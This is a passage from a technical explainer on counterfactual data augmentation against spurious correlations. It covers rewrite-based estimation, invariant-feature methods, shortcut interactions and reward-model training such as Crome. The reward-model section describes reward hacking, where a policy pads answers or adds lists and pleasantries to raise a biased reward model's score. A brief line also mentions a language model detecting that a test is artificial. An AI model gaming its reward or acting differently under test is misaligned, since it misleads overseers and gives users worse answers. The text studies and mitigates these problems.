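| Original | No | No | No | 0 |
| Rewrite | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.5 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | No | No | Yes | 2 |

The true value for politeness is 1, but the single-rewrite estimate is 3.5 and the RATE estimate is 1.5. The RATE estimate is still too high because RATE cancels the effect of the spelling correction but not the effect of the change in length. Correcting for length requires a separate control, such as asking for rewrites of equal length and discarding any that are longer or shorter.

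RATE corrects an average but does not repair individual pairs. The round trip is still useful for checking training data, because if the second rewrite does not restore the original scores, something else has changed. One could also train on the two rewrites instead of the original and one rewrite, though Reber and colleagues used them only for measurement. Any remaining side effects make the pairs noisy, which limits how many spurious features they can rule out.

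### The edit leaves a trace

Even a correct edit may be recognisable as an edit. Kaushik and colleagues trained models to tell the original texts from the crowd workers' revisions. The table gives the models' accuracy as a percentage.

| Model | Film reviews | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the larger class | 50.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Support vector machine | 67.4 | 46.6 | 51.0 |
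| Naive Bayes (another simple classifier) | 69.2 | 66.7 | 66.6 |
| BERT | 77.3 | 64.8 | 69.7 |

All three models could often recognise a revised review. In the inference tests, each original had two revisions, and none of the models did much better than always answering "revised".

A trace is most harmful when it goes with one label. If editors only ever turned negative reviews into positive ones, any sign of editing would predict "positive". Flipping the labels of both classes equally prevents that, but the trace can still bring an old shortcut back. Take the earlier example of 200 reviews, where "horror" goes with "negative" in 80% of the originals and 20% of the copies. Over the whole set, the genre word alone gives the right label half the time. A model that could always recognise a copy would be right 80% of the time, by counting "horror" against a film in originals and in its favour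 in copies. With BERT's 77.3% accuracy at recognising copies, and assuming that its mistakes fall evenly, the figure is

$$0.773 \times 0.8 + 0.227 \times 0.2 \approx 0.66$$

That is enough to make the genre word useful to the model again. Real reviews carry no trace of editing, so the model would treat them as originals and count "horror" as a sign of a negative review, just as it would have without the edited reviews in its training data. A similar problem arises when a language model detects that a test is artificial.

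Kaushik and colleagues raised this worry but did not test whether their sentiment classifiers behaved this way. The gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp suggest that the trace did not cancel the benefit of the edits. The obvious remedy is to pass the originals through the same editor, with an instruction to keep the label and the chosen feature, so that they carry the same trace. Retraining the detector then shows whether this worked, if the detector is a strong model, since a support vector machine would have missed much of what BERT found in the reviews.

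### The edits inherit a bias

Each edit can look right even when the set as a whole is biased. This happens in Mouli and colleagues' example of judging whether product reviews are helpful, where the editor considers only the most likely kind of reviewer. The table lists the cases when half of all reviewers like the product and one in ten is sarcastic.

| Reviewer | Feeling | Share of reviews | Tone | Tone if the feeling were reversed |
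|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Likes it | 45% | Positive | Negative |
| Straightforward | Dislikes it | 45% | Negative | Positive |
| Sarcastic | Likes it | 5% | Neutral | Positive |
| Sarcastic | Dislikes it | 5% | Positive | Neutral |

Nine in ten positive-sounding reviews come from straightforward reviewers, so the editor gives every copy of these reviews a negative tone. As a result, no pair contains both a positive review and a neutral one. If the classifier is later used on a site with many sarcastic reviewers, half the reviews there could be neutral.

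The failure in this example occurs only if the training set has few or no neutral reviews, which is possible when they make up only 5% of the total. A neutral review can only come from a sarcastic reviewer who likes the product, so an editor who started from one would guess correctly and write a positive copy, which would link the two tones. Mouli and colleagues prove the general point with a separate linear example, but they report no training experiment. They recommend that editors work from all the likely contexts, either by drawing them at random in proportion to their probability or by suggesting them to human annotators.

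Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, consider the bias that comes from a common cause, or confounder, such as the site that influences both genre and verdict in film reviews. They measure it by how much one feature reveals about another. With *Z*₀ as the causal feature and *Z_i* as a spurious one, the measure is

$$\mathrm{CNF}(Z_0; Z_i) = 2\,I(Z_0; Z_i) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(Z_0, Z_i)}{p(Z_0)\,p(Z_i)}\right]$$

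where *I* is the mutual information, which is zero when the features are independent. For the 200 reviews, *I* between genre and verdict is 0.28 bits before editing. It falls to 0.18 if the editor copies only a tenth of the reviews, and to zero with a copy of every review.

Many common edits barely change this number. CutMix, for example, pastes patches of one picture into another. If nearly every 1 in the training data is white on green, a patch from a 1 still has white strokes on green. Reddy and colleagues prove that changing the causal feature independently of the rest removes the link, as does changing all the spurious features that share a cause with it. They recommend changing only the causal feature, such as by redrawing a white 1 on green as a white 7 on green, because this doesn't require a list of the spurious features. The result applies only to the generated images. If generated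 images with no link were added to an equal number of originals with an 80% link, the link in the pooled data would still be 65%.

The tests used digits, each of which nearly always had its own colour or texture in training but not in the test set, and celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlated with gender. The table shows percentage accuracy. A GAN is an older type of image generator than a diffusion model.

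| Training data | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textured digits and backgrounds | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 69.8 | 50.1 | 41.8 | 91.2 |
| No edits, unusual examples repeated | 75.4 | 57.4 | 45.5 | 92.6 |
| CutMix | 43.7 | 32.0 | 16.6 | 91.1 |
| Causal feature changed by a GAN | 61.3 | 41.0 | 17.5 | 90.8 |
| Causal feature changed by a diffusion model | 80.3 | 73.8 | 62.7 | 94.7 |

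On all four datasets, the edit gave the best result when a diffusion model made it, but was worse than no edit when a GAN made it. Reddy and colleagues did not use a diffusion model for the other kinds of edit, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from changing only the causal feature and how much came from using a better generator.

The generators also needed unbiased training examples, so Reddy and colleagues used the small part of the data where digits did not appear in their usual colours. A generator trained on the rest would probably draw a 7 in its usual colours, and its images would then strengthen the correlation between digit and colour that they were meant to break.

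### A checklist

1. Compare each copy with its original by program. Discard unchanged copies and copies in the wrong language, and confirm that the chosen feature changed if a line of code can test for it.
2. Have a judge model from another family label the remaining copies without seeing the intended labels. Then have people check a random sample, including some copies that the judge rejected.
3. Measure length, spelling and any other known features before and after the edit. For a sample of copies, reverse the edit and see whether the result matches the original.
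4. List the circumstances that could have produced the originals, such as sarcasm, and add copies for any likely ones that the editor ignored.
5. Pool the copies with the originals and count how often the chosen feature still goes with each label.
6. Train a strong classifier to tell copies from originals. If it beats chance, find out what gives the copies away, edit again and repeat the earlier checks on the new versions.

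## Working out how many features a set of pairs can rule out

Even pairs that pass every check rule out only the spurious features they vary. The number of pairs needed to rule out all the spurious features depends on how many there are, how clean the pairs are and what kind of model learns from them. Theorists first worked on the same problem for whole environments, and the numbers they found are much of the reason pairs are appealing.

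### The cost of whole environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse the method with a model of the data like Joshi and He's. For a label *y* of 1 or −1, the causal features *z_c* and the spurious features *z_e* in environment *e* follow

$$z_c \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

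The average μ_c and the variance σ_c² are the same in every environment, while μ_e and σ_e² differ between environments. The learner has unlimited data from each environment, but it observes only an input *x* = *f*(*z_c*, *z_e*) that mixes the features.

Suppose that *f* is linear and there are *d* spurious dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, except in a few degenerate cases, invariant risk minimization ignores all the spurious dimensions if it has more than *d* environments. If it has *d* environments or fewer and their averages μ_e are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), some predictor uses spurious features, meets the invariance condition and has a lower training error than the best predictor that uses only causal features. The method will therefore select a predictor that fails in other environments.

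Suppose there are two spurious features and two environments, and all the variances are 1. Among positive examples, the two features average 3 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 3 in the second. Each feature's link with the label changes, but their sum averages 4 in both environments, so the best weight on the sum stays the same and the sum looks like a causal feature. In a third environment with averages of −3 and −1, the sum would average −4, which would show that it isn't causal. In general, each environment adds one equation that the weights on the spurious features must satisfy, and *d* weights can satisfy *d* equations.

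With 1,000 spurious dimensions, the method needs 1,001 environments. Later work lowers the number by assuming more about the data.

*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) looks directly for the spurious subspace, the set of directions in feature space along which only spurious features change. Its first method averages the positive examples in each environment. The causal part of this average is the same in every environment, so the difference between any two averages lies in the spurious subspace. *E* environments give *E* − 1 independent differences, so the method needs *d* + 1 environments. This doesn't reduce the number of environments needed, but it avoids the difficult optimization that invariant risk minimization requires.

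With *k* classes, each class supplies its own set of differences. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) uses this to reduce the requirement to ⌈*d*/*k*⌉ + 1. This reduction doesn't apply to the two-class model above because its two averages are mirror images, so the second class adds no new information.

The second method in the 2022 paper compares covariances, which describe how the inputs spread around their averages. Subtracting one environment's covariance from the other's cancels the causal part:

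$$\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2 = (\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)\,BB^\top$$

Here *B* is the matrix that turns spurious features into inputs. The difference reveals every spurious direction at once, so two environments are enough for any *d*. But this assumes that moving to a new environment scales the variance of all the spurious features by the same factor. The method would miss a feature whose variance didn't change.

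Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, allow the spurious covariances to take almost any form, provided they also contain some randomness. In each round, their method takes a new group of environments, keeps the largest set of directions whose covariance matches across the group, and discards the rest. A spurious direction may match by coincidence in one group but is unlikely to match again in the next. Each round at least halves the number of spurious dimensions, so 1,000 of them take about 10 rounds. The theorem leaves constants and logarithmic factors in the group size unspecified, so it doesn't give an exact number of environments. Chen and colleagues mention that a constant number would be enough under their assumptions, but call the algorithm that achieves this extremely brittle.

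| Method | Environments needed | For *d* = 1,000 | Extra assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant risk minimization | *d* + 1 | 1,001 | Spurious averages and variances differ enough |
| Subspace recovery from averages | *d* + 1 | 1,001 | Spurious averages differ enough |
| The same with *k* classes | *d*/*k* rounded up, plus 1 | 101 with 10 classes | Each class adds new directions |
| Iterative feature matching | Proportional to log *d* | About 10 groups | Spurious covariances are partly random |
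| Subspace recovery from covariances | 2 | 2 | All spurious variances change by the same factor |

All five counts assume a linear mixture and unlimited data. Wang and colleagues tested subspace recovery on real images by applying it to the features inside trained networks. One test used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds, with the two backgrounds as the environments. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background, rose from 62.9% to 76.1% with averages and to 82.5% with covariances. With features from CLIP, averages did better than covariances, raising accuracy from 53.0% to 71.8%, compared with 55.8% for covariances. The method with the lowest count in the table depends most on its assumptions.

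### Three ways to use a pair

Unlike unpaired data from another environment, a counterfactual pair records which example in that environment corresponds to which example in the original one. A trainer can use this correspondence in three ways.

Pooling means adding the copies to the training data and training as usual, as with the 200 film reviews earlier. It works with any model, but each feature's edits have less effect as more features are edited. Suppose two spurious features each agree with the label in 80% of the originals, and the editor makes two copies of every example, each with a different feature changed. A feature then agrees with the label in 80% of the originals, 20% of its own copies and 80% of the other feature's copies, or 60% overall. With ten features and ten copies, the figure is about 75%, close to the original 80%.

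*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) avoids the dilution by editing every training example and randomizing all the chosen features in each. In simulations where only half of the examples were edited, the model kept some weight on the randomized features.

A penalty leaves the model free to give the two members of a pair different outputs but charges it for the difference:

$$\min_h \sum_i \ell(h(x_i), y_i) + \lambda \sum_j \big(h(x_j) - h(x'_j)\big)^2$$

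where ℓ is the usual loss, *x′_j* is the edited copy of *x_j*, and λ sets the size of the charge. The pairs don't need labels, but someone has to choose λ. Ordinary validation data favours a small value, because the spurious feature still helps there.

A constraint forbids the difference altogether:

$$\min_h \sum_i \ell(h(x_i), y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x_j) = h(x'_j) \ \text{ for every pair } j$$

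This version makes it possible to count exactly what the pairs rule out.

### Each clean pair removes one direction

Let the model be linear, so that its score is θ·*x*, where θ is a list of weights. The constraint θ·*x* = θ·*x′* is the same as

$$\theta \cdot \delta = 0, \qquad \delta = x - x'$$

The weights must therefore be perpendicular to the difference δ, which removes one direction the model can use. If the pairs are clean, every δ lies in the spurious subspace, which has *d* dimensions. The differences from *d* pairs span that subspace if they are linearly independent, and the model then can't use any spurious feature. For *d* = 1,000 this takes 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 examples, compared with 1,001 whole environments. Further assumptions can lower the count here too. A bound for Crome, the method for reward models mentioned earlier, grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious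 features.

Suppose a film-review classifier has three spurious features, the counts of "horror", "script" and "minutes", and is trained with two pairs. In the first pair, the editor deletes "horror", so δ is (1, 0, 0) and the weight on "horror" must be zero. In the second, the editor deletes both "horror" and "script", so δ is (1, 1, 0) and the weights on those two words must add up to zero. Since the weight on "horror" is zero, the weight on "script" must be too. Neither pair restricts the weight on "minutes". If that word is more common in negative reviews in the training data, the classifier will still give it a negative weight.

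Deleting "horror" from a thousand more reviews would give the same δ and rule out nothing further. The directions also need not correspond to single words. If the second pair had replaced "script" with "minutes", δ would be (0, 1, −1), which only forces the two weights to be equal, so the classifier could still give both words negative weights. Coverage in a linear model therefore depends on the number of independent directions, which the number of pairs and the number of words edited don't reliably indicate.

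### Allowing for noisy pairs

Real edits also change features that should stay fixed. Suppose there is one spurious feature and one causal feature, and an edit meant to produce the difference (1, 0) produces (1, 0.1). The constraint then gives the spurious feature a weight of −0.1 times the causal one, which is a small error. But if a second edit produces (1, −0.1), only zero weights on both features satisfy both constraints, so the model can't use the causal feature either. Adding noisy pairs can therefore make the result worse when the constraints are strict.

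Bai and colleagues deal with this in their training method, noisy counterfactual matching, by removing only the main directions in which the pairs differ.

1. Subtract each copy from its original and put the differences side by side as the columns of a matrix.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how strongly the differences point along them.
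3. Choose a number *r* and delete the top *r* directions from every training example.
4. Train an ordinary linear classifier on what remains.

In the example of the two noisy edits, the decomposition ranks the direction (1, 0) first with a strength of 1.41 and (0, 1) second with a strength of 0.14. With *r* = 1, the method deletes exactly the spurious feature and keeps the causal one.

Bai and colleagues also bound the loss in a new environment, assuming that only spurious features change there. The logarithmic loss can't change by more than the score does, so the extra loss is at most the average change in the score when the spurious features take their new values. For logistic regression this leads to

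$$\text{test loss} \le \text{training loss} + \|\theta\| \left( \frac{2\sqrt{\lambda_1}}{\sigma_s - \sigma_{s+1}}\,\|\varepsilon\| + \sqrt{\lambda_{s+1}} \right)$$

where *s* is the smaller of *r* and *d*. The other terms are as follows.

- The training loss is the loss after the deletion, so it rises if the method deletes anything useful.
- ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights, which magnify any change in the inputs.
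- λ₁ measures how far the new environment moves the spurious features along the direction that moves most.
- ‖ε‖ is the size of the noise in the differences.
- σ_s − σ_{s+1} is the gap in strength between the weakest direction the method should delete and the next one, for clean pairs. If *r* is at least *d*, this is simply how strongly the pairs vary the spurious direction that they vary least.
- λ_{s+1} measures the largest movement along the directions that remain when the method deletes only *s* of them.

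The result requires that the clean differences span the whole spurious subspace and that the noise be no larger than about 29% of the gap. The paper prints the second condition with the symbol for the strongest clean difference, but the condition could never hold that way, so it must refer to the noise. Without any pairs, the extra term is ‖θ‖√λ₁. With all the spurious directions deleted and the noise at its highest permitted level, the term falls to 59% of that value for weights of the same size. If a set of pairs varies one spurious feature only faintly, the gap is small, and even slight noise can hide that feature.

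Nobody knows *d* in practice, so *r* is a guess. If *r* is too small, the last term remains, and it could be large if the new environment changes a neglected feature a lot. If *r* is too large, the last term disappears, but the method starts deleting causal directions and the training loss rises. Setting *r* too small is harder to notice, because leaving a spurious feature in place raises accuracy on ordinary validation data, while losing causal information lowers it.

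### Tests on synthetic data and images

Bai and colleagues first tested the count on synthetic data with 100 features, 20 of them spurious. Twenty clean pairs were enough for their classifier to match one trained directly on the test environment, as the theory predicts. A little noise in the pairs made no difference, but more noise lowered accuracy. When they fixed the number of pairs at 100 and varied *r*, test accuracy peaked at about *r* = 20 for clean or slightly noisy pairs. For noisier pairs, deleting slightly more than 20 directions worked better, because the decomposition had begun to mix spurious and causal features.

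They then trained linear classifiers on CLIP features. The table gives percentage accuracy on the test environment for Colored MNIST, averaged across unseen styles for PACS, and on the worst group for Waterbirds. The nearest-neighbour pairs are similar, unedited images from different environments. The penalty method is MatchDG, which makes the model's representations of paired examples more similar.

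| Pairs | Use of the pairs | Colored MNIST | PACS | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.3 | 93.7 | 78.1 |
| Random | Directions deleted | 17.6 | 65.3 | 26.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | Directions deleted | 64.9 | 95.3 | 52.1 |
| Counterfactual | Directions deleted | 69.3 | – | 81.2 |
| Counterfactual | Penalty | 18.1 | – | 53.6 |

Counterfactual pairs raised accuracy on Colored MNIST from 9.3% to 69.3%, close to the 73.0% scored by a classifier trained on the test environment itself. But LISA, a method that blends training examples with the same label or from the same environment, also scored 69.3% without any counterfactual pairs. On Waterbirds, LISA scored 72.2%, below the classifier trained without pairs. Counterfactual pairs raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 3.1 points, but average accuracy fell by about 2 points.

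On Waterbirds, random pairs lowered worst-group accuracy by 51 points, far more than the counterfactual pairs raised it. Two random bird photographs differ in species, pose and size as well as background, so removing their differences also removes information about the bird. Nearest-neighbour pairs were adequate for digits, which look much alike apart from their colour, but not for birds. The penalty did poorly even with good pairs. Bai and colleagues chose the settings using data from the training environments, where colour still predicts the label, which may have led them to choose too weak a penalty.

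### When the model can combine features

The count of *d* pairs holds for a model that adds up its features. A more flexible model might count "horror" against a film only when "script" also appears. If the editor deletes "horror" from a review that doesn't mention a script, the model already gives both versions the same output, so the pair doesn't rule out that use of "horror".

If there are 20 spurious features, each either present or absent, they form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of all 20. Whether the number of features, pairs or combinations matters depends on the model.

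| Kind of model | What the pairs have to cover | Clean pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up single features | 20 features | 20 |
| Also uses products of two features | 20 features and 190 products | 210 |
| Can compute any function | 1,048,576 combinations | 1,048,575 |

The last figure follows because each pair forces the model to treat two combinations alike, and linking *N* combinations into one group takes *N* − 1 links. Those links cover only one setting of the causal features. A model that can treat a spurious feature differently for each kind of film needs *N* − 1 links for each kind. The second row likewise leaves out products of a spurious feature and a causal one.

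The editor needs only 20 kinds of edit in every row, but the number of different contexts in which to make each one grows. Deleting "horror" from long and short reviews, with and without "script", removes the same direction every time in the first kind of model, but different directions in the second and third. So it is worth spreading a fixed number of edits over varied originals.

Neural networks can in principle compute almost any function, which puts them in the last row. For environments with a nonlinear mixture, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the ideal one on nearly all the training data and almost satisfies the penalized form of invariant risk minimization. In environments far enough from the training ones, it behaves like a model with no protection against spurious correlations. If those correlations reverse, it can be wrong more than 95% of the time.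 Ruling out this predictor requires training environments that roughly cover the space of possible ones.

In practice, training seems to favour simpler functions. Alavi trained a network to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial shortcuts (spurious features that a model uses): a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. The training sets covered every selection of the four. Adding up the effects of reversing each shortcut alone explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy when several were reversed. For features this simple and separate, the network behaved much as the first row of the table describes. Whether this holds for features such as tone or genre is unknown.

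Even for a linear classifier on top of a network, *d* is the number of directions in the network's representation. Bender and colleagues' attempt to delete a single direction suggested that one feature with an everyday name may occupy several.

### How unvaried features fill the gap

In the film-review example, the weight on "minutes" remained because nobody varied the word. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that reducing a model's use of one shortcut can even increase its reliance on others. They saw this when they ran earlier methods, which had mostly assumed a single shortcut, on two new tests. In UrbanCars, the label is the type of car, and both the background and a nearby object correlate with it. ImageNet-W adds a watermark to ImageNet photographs. Their own remedy trains an ensemble of final layers on top of a shared network.

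Alavi found the same with a method that trains a second time, giving extra weight to the examples a first model got wrong. On UrbanCars, the method closed the accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds but widened the gap for nearby objects to 16.4 points.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, compared the strength of two shortcuts by training classifiers on different versions of ImageNet photographs and testing them with random backgrounds and watermarks. Classifiers trained with informative backgrounds did worst, those trained with informative watermarks did better, and those trained with both fell in between. They conclude that removing a weak shortcut may push a model towards a stronger one, but the evidence is indirect because they added shortcuts rather than removing them. Their method trains one model to be less overconfident, then hides random parts of the input from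 a second model while training it to spread its attention like the first. The method doesn't identify any particular shortcut.

Alavi offers an explanation that doesn't require the model to rely more on any feature. In a linear model with independent features, each feature contributes a term of size log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) to the model's score, where *p* is the probability that the feature agrees with the label. Editing a feature at random removes its contribution and leaves the others unchanged.

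Suppose a car's shape indicates its type correctly 80% of the time, the background 90% and a nearby object 75%. Their votes are 1.39, 2.20 and 1.10. The table adds up the votes for cars whose shape indicates the right type, counting the vote of a misleading feature as negative. The model is right when the total is above zero.

| Picture | No edits | Object varied | Background varied | Both varied |
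|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background and object | 4.68 | 3.58 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| Unusual background | 0.29 | −0.81 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| Unusual object | 2.48 | 3.58 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| Both unusual | −1.91 | −0.81 | 0.29 | 1.39 |

Before any edits, the model classifies a car on an unusual background correctly only because the object and shape together outweigh the background. Varying the object removes this accidental support, and the model starts to get these pictures wrong. The background's contribution has not changed, although the model appears to rely on it more. The lowest total still improves, from −1.91 to −0.81. Alavi proves that in the linear model, worst-group accuracy never falls as coverage grows, though accuracy on a particular group may.

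The table also shows that full coverage isn't always necessary. Varying the background alone makes every total positive, because the shape outweighs the object. This works whenever the causal features outweigh all the unvaried spurious features combined, so an editor with a limited budget should vary the strongest spurious features first.

The same pattern appeared in photographs. Alavi made a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut. Varying the background lowered accuracy on birds with an unusual watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, and varying the watermark lowered accuracy on birds with an unusual background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% without edits, 85.8% with the watermark varied, 93.4% with the background varied and 98.2% with both varied.

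### What limits coverage

The number of pairs is rarely the main obstacle. Twenty pairs ruled out 20 features in the synthetic test, and language models and image generators can now produce thousands of edits. The number of pairs could become the main obstacle if a model combined its features in complicated ways, but the networks tested so far showed little sign of doing so.

Noise is a more serious limit, and partial coverage makes it worse. In Alavi's linear model, a bad edit changes the causal feature but keeps the old label, which weakens the causal vote. Let *p* be the reliability of the causal feature and *R* the total vote of the unvaried spurious features. The model stays right on every group as long as the share of bad edits is below

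$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}$$

where σ turns a vote back into a probability. With the numbers for the cars, varying both features tolerates anything up to 50% bad edits, but varying only the background tolerates just 8%. The tolerance is lower when one class is much more common than the other. In the Waterbirds test with only the background varied, 5% of bad edits reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

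Edits can also fail by leaving the spurious feature unchanged. Alavi compared exact edits, made from the benchmark's own components, with edits made by an image generator. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy was 20.0% without edits, 94.1% with exact edits and 72.0% with generated ones. Only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed an automatic check had really changed the background, across the datasets where this could be measured. On a test of blond hair and gender, the generated edits didn't help.

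The program behind these results found the shortcuts automatically. It compared pictures the classifier got wrong with pictures it got right, then tested the differences with edits. It identified the background and the nearby object on UrbanCars, and gender in the portraits. Alavi concludes that the quality of the editor was the limiting factor on these datasets. But the datasets' designers had chosen one or two shortcuts that are easy to put into words. In natural language inference, the same kind of search confirmed only features of style. Training on all 12 available types of rewrite did at least as well as training on any selection of them. It reached 64.7% accuracy on a difficult test set, compared with 59.0% without edits.

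Features can also mask one another. In a test with eight artificial shortcuts, changing one seldom changed the classifier's answer, because the other seven outweighed it. A search based on changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one based on changes in the score found all eight.

More or cleaner pairs can't make up for not knowing which features to vary. When Alavi varied four of those eight shortcuts perfectly, the protection did not extend to the other four, and accuracy fell by 42 points on pictures where only unvaried shortcuts were misleading. Choosing the features still takes the kind of prior knowledge that Bai and colleagues place at level 1 or 2, and the mathematics can only be used to work out how much a given choice will achieve.

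## Training reward models on edited answers

Developers use a reward model's scores to train another model, called the policy, or to choose among its outputs. The reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same question, where a person or an AI system has marked one answer as better. The usual training objective is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the first answer is the better one:

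$$P(A_1 \succ A_2 \mid Q) = \sigma(s_1 - s_2) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}}$$

Here *Q* is the question, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are 2 and 1, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula ignores why an answer won. Suppose the longer answer wins 65% of the training pairs, perhaps because longer answers tend to contain more information. A model given only the lengths would fit the data best by adding a bonus of log(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, to the longer answer's score. If the full model keeps that bonus, a short answer that should score 0.5 higher than a padded one will score lower instead. Lists, polite openings and agreement with the user can earn a bonus in the same way. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example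 of a user who asks for one survey question about customer experience. A biased reward model might well prefer a 14-item form that opens with "Sure!" and ends by thanking the user over the better answer, which is a single question.

Shortcuts do more damage in a reward model than in an ordinary classifier, because the policy is trained to produce whatever raises the score. If the reward model favors long answers, the policy learns to pad, since padding an answer is easier than making it more accurate, and length stops being a sign of quality. The policy's answers are in effect a new environment, where training favors answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) notes that combining several reward models can help but does not eliminate it.

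### Two earlier remedies

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RRM* that standard training can't separate qualities that depend on the prompt from artifacts that don't. They add training pairs that reuse existing answers without rewriting them. Some pairs compare an answer to the prompt with an answer to a different prompt, and label the first as better. Others put two answers under a prompt that neither was written for, and label them a tie. If only one of the tied answers has bullet points, a model that rewards bullet points would prefer it, and the tie label penalises that preference.

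This method assumes only that an answer to one question is usually a bad answer to another. But the first kind of pair teaches the model little beyond relevance, and neither kind helps it distinguish accurate from inaccurate answers on the same subject.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a penalty for spurious features. The penalty uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of distance between two distributions that is zero when they match. If the feature is length, the penalty grows as the model's outputs for short and long answers become more different. Someone has to list the spurious features in advance and measure each one, and the model can still use any that are missing from the list. If the long answers in a dataset are better on average, an ideal reward model would also give them higher scores on average, but a penalty applied to all answers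 together would discourage this.

### Crome, step by step

Srivastava and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published Crome in June 2025. It requires a list of causal attributes, the qualities that make an answer good, which a language model writes for each question. It does not require a list of spurious attributes. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) published a revised version under the same title at the ICLR conference.

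The main experiments start from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs. In one pair, the user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The preferred answer lists greenhouse gases and land use, explains that the gases trap heat, and adds that climate change has other causes. The rejected answer has a similar table with less explanation, and refers the reader to a "Table 1" that doesn't exist.

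1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, names five attributes that matter for this question and weights them: accuracy (0.30), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.20), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.10). It also lists five things that raise or lower each attribute. Format is often a spurious feature, but it is a causal one here because the user asked for a table.
2. Gemini makes the preferred answer worse, one attribute at a time. In the inaccurate version, greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter". In the incomplete version, the description column is empty. Each pair carries the label "original better".
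3. Gemini improves the rejected answer in the same way. The more accurate version explains the greenhouse effect, and the better-formatted one adds an introduction and drops the reference to Table 1. Each pair carries the label "edited version better".
4. A language model checks that each edit made a large change to the chosen attribute and left the others alone. Nine of the ten edits passed. The more concise version of the rejected answer failed, having lost the table's header.
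5. The program puts pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them ties. The original climate answer and its "brighter sky" version could go under a question about two standards for serial cables, for instance. One is more accurate about the climate, but neither is any use to someone asking about cables.
6. A plain reward model, trained only on the original pairs, estimates which answer in each new pair is better. The program keeps the pair only if the estimate differs from the label by more than 0.2. If the plain model already gives the better answer a 90% chance, the pair is dropped, but at 70% it stays. A tie stays if the plain model gives either answer more than a 70% chance, which suggests that it is responding to something irrelevant.

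These steps first produce about 20 new pairs for each original pair. After filtering, the whole training set is about 3.5 times its original size. Writing about 600,000 answers cost about $120, and training an RRM model cost about $300.

The climate example also shows how hard it is to change one attribute at a time. The more accurate, more complete and clearer versions of the rejected answer all add nearly the same statement, that the gases trap heat, so the three pairs capture nearly the same difference. All three versions are longer than the original, so training on them rewards length as well as quality. Across the whole dataset this bias seems to be small, because the differences in length between better and worse answers cluster more tightly around zero in the edited pairs than in the original ones.

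The filter can raise the share of wrong labels because it cannot distinguish a mislabeled pair from one that the plain model has misjudged. Suppose 50 of 1,000 edited pairs are mislabeled, and the plain model is confidently right about 70% of all pairs. The filter keeps 285 of the 950 good pairs but nearly all of the mislabeled ones, so the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to as much as 15%. The check in step 4 therefore has to be reliable.

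### The two-part loss

The final model trains on the original and edited pairs together:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

For a preference pair, Δ is the score of the better answer minus the score of the worse one. For a tie it is the difference between the two scores in either order. The loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. It rises to 0.81 when they differ by 1 and to 1.55 when they differ by 3. The weight λ is 1 in the experiments. (Both versions of the paper print the second part with the opposite sign, which would reward the model for separating tied answers, so this must be a slip.)

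The ties matter because ideal quality edits provide no direct evidence about spurious features. If both answers have the same length, for example, length cancels out of Δ. In the film reviews, by contrast, each edited copy has its own label. The original pairs in Crome's training set still favor longer answers, and the ties are the only pairs designed to counteract that.

### The theorem and its assumptions

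The 2025 version includes a theorem about how many spurious attributes the method can handle. Let *c* be the number of causal attributes, *s* the number of spurious ones and *n* the number of edited pairs. Each attribute is either +1 or −1. The true reward is a weighted sum of causal attributes and products of two causal attributes, with most of the weights equal to zero. The learner may also use spurious attributes and products that include them. Among all the weights that fit the pairs exactly, it chooses those whose absolute values have the smallest sum, a standard way to find a solution with few nonzero weights. The theorem states that, with high probability,

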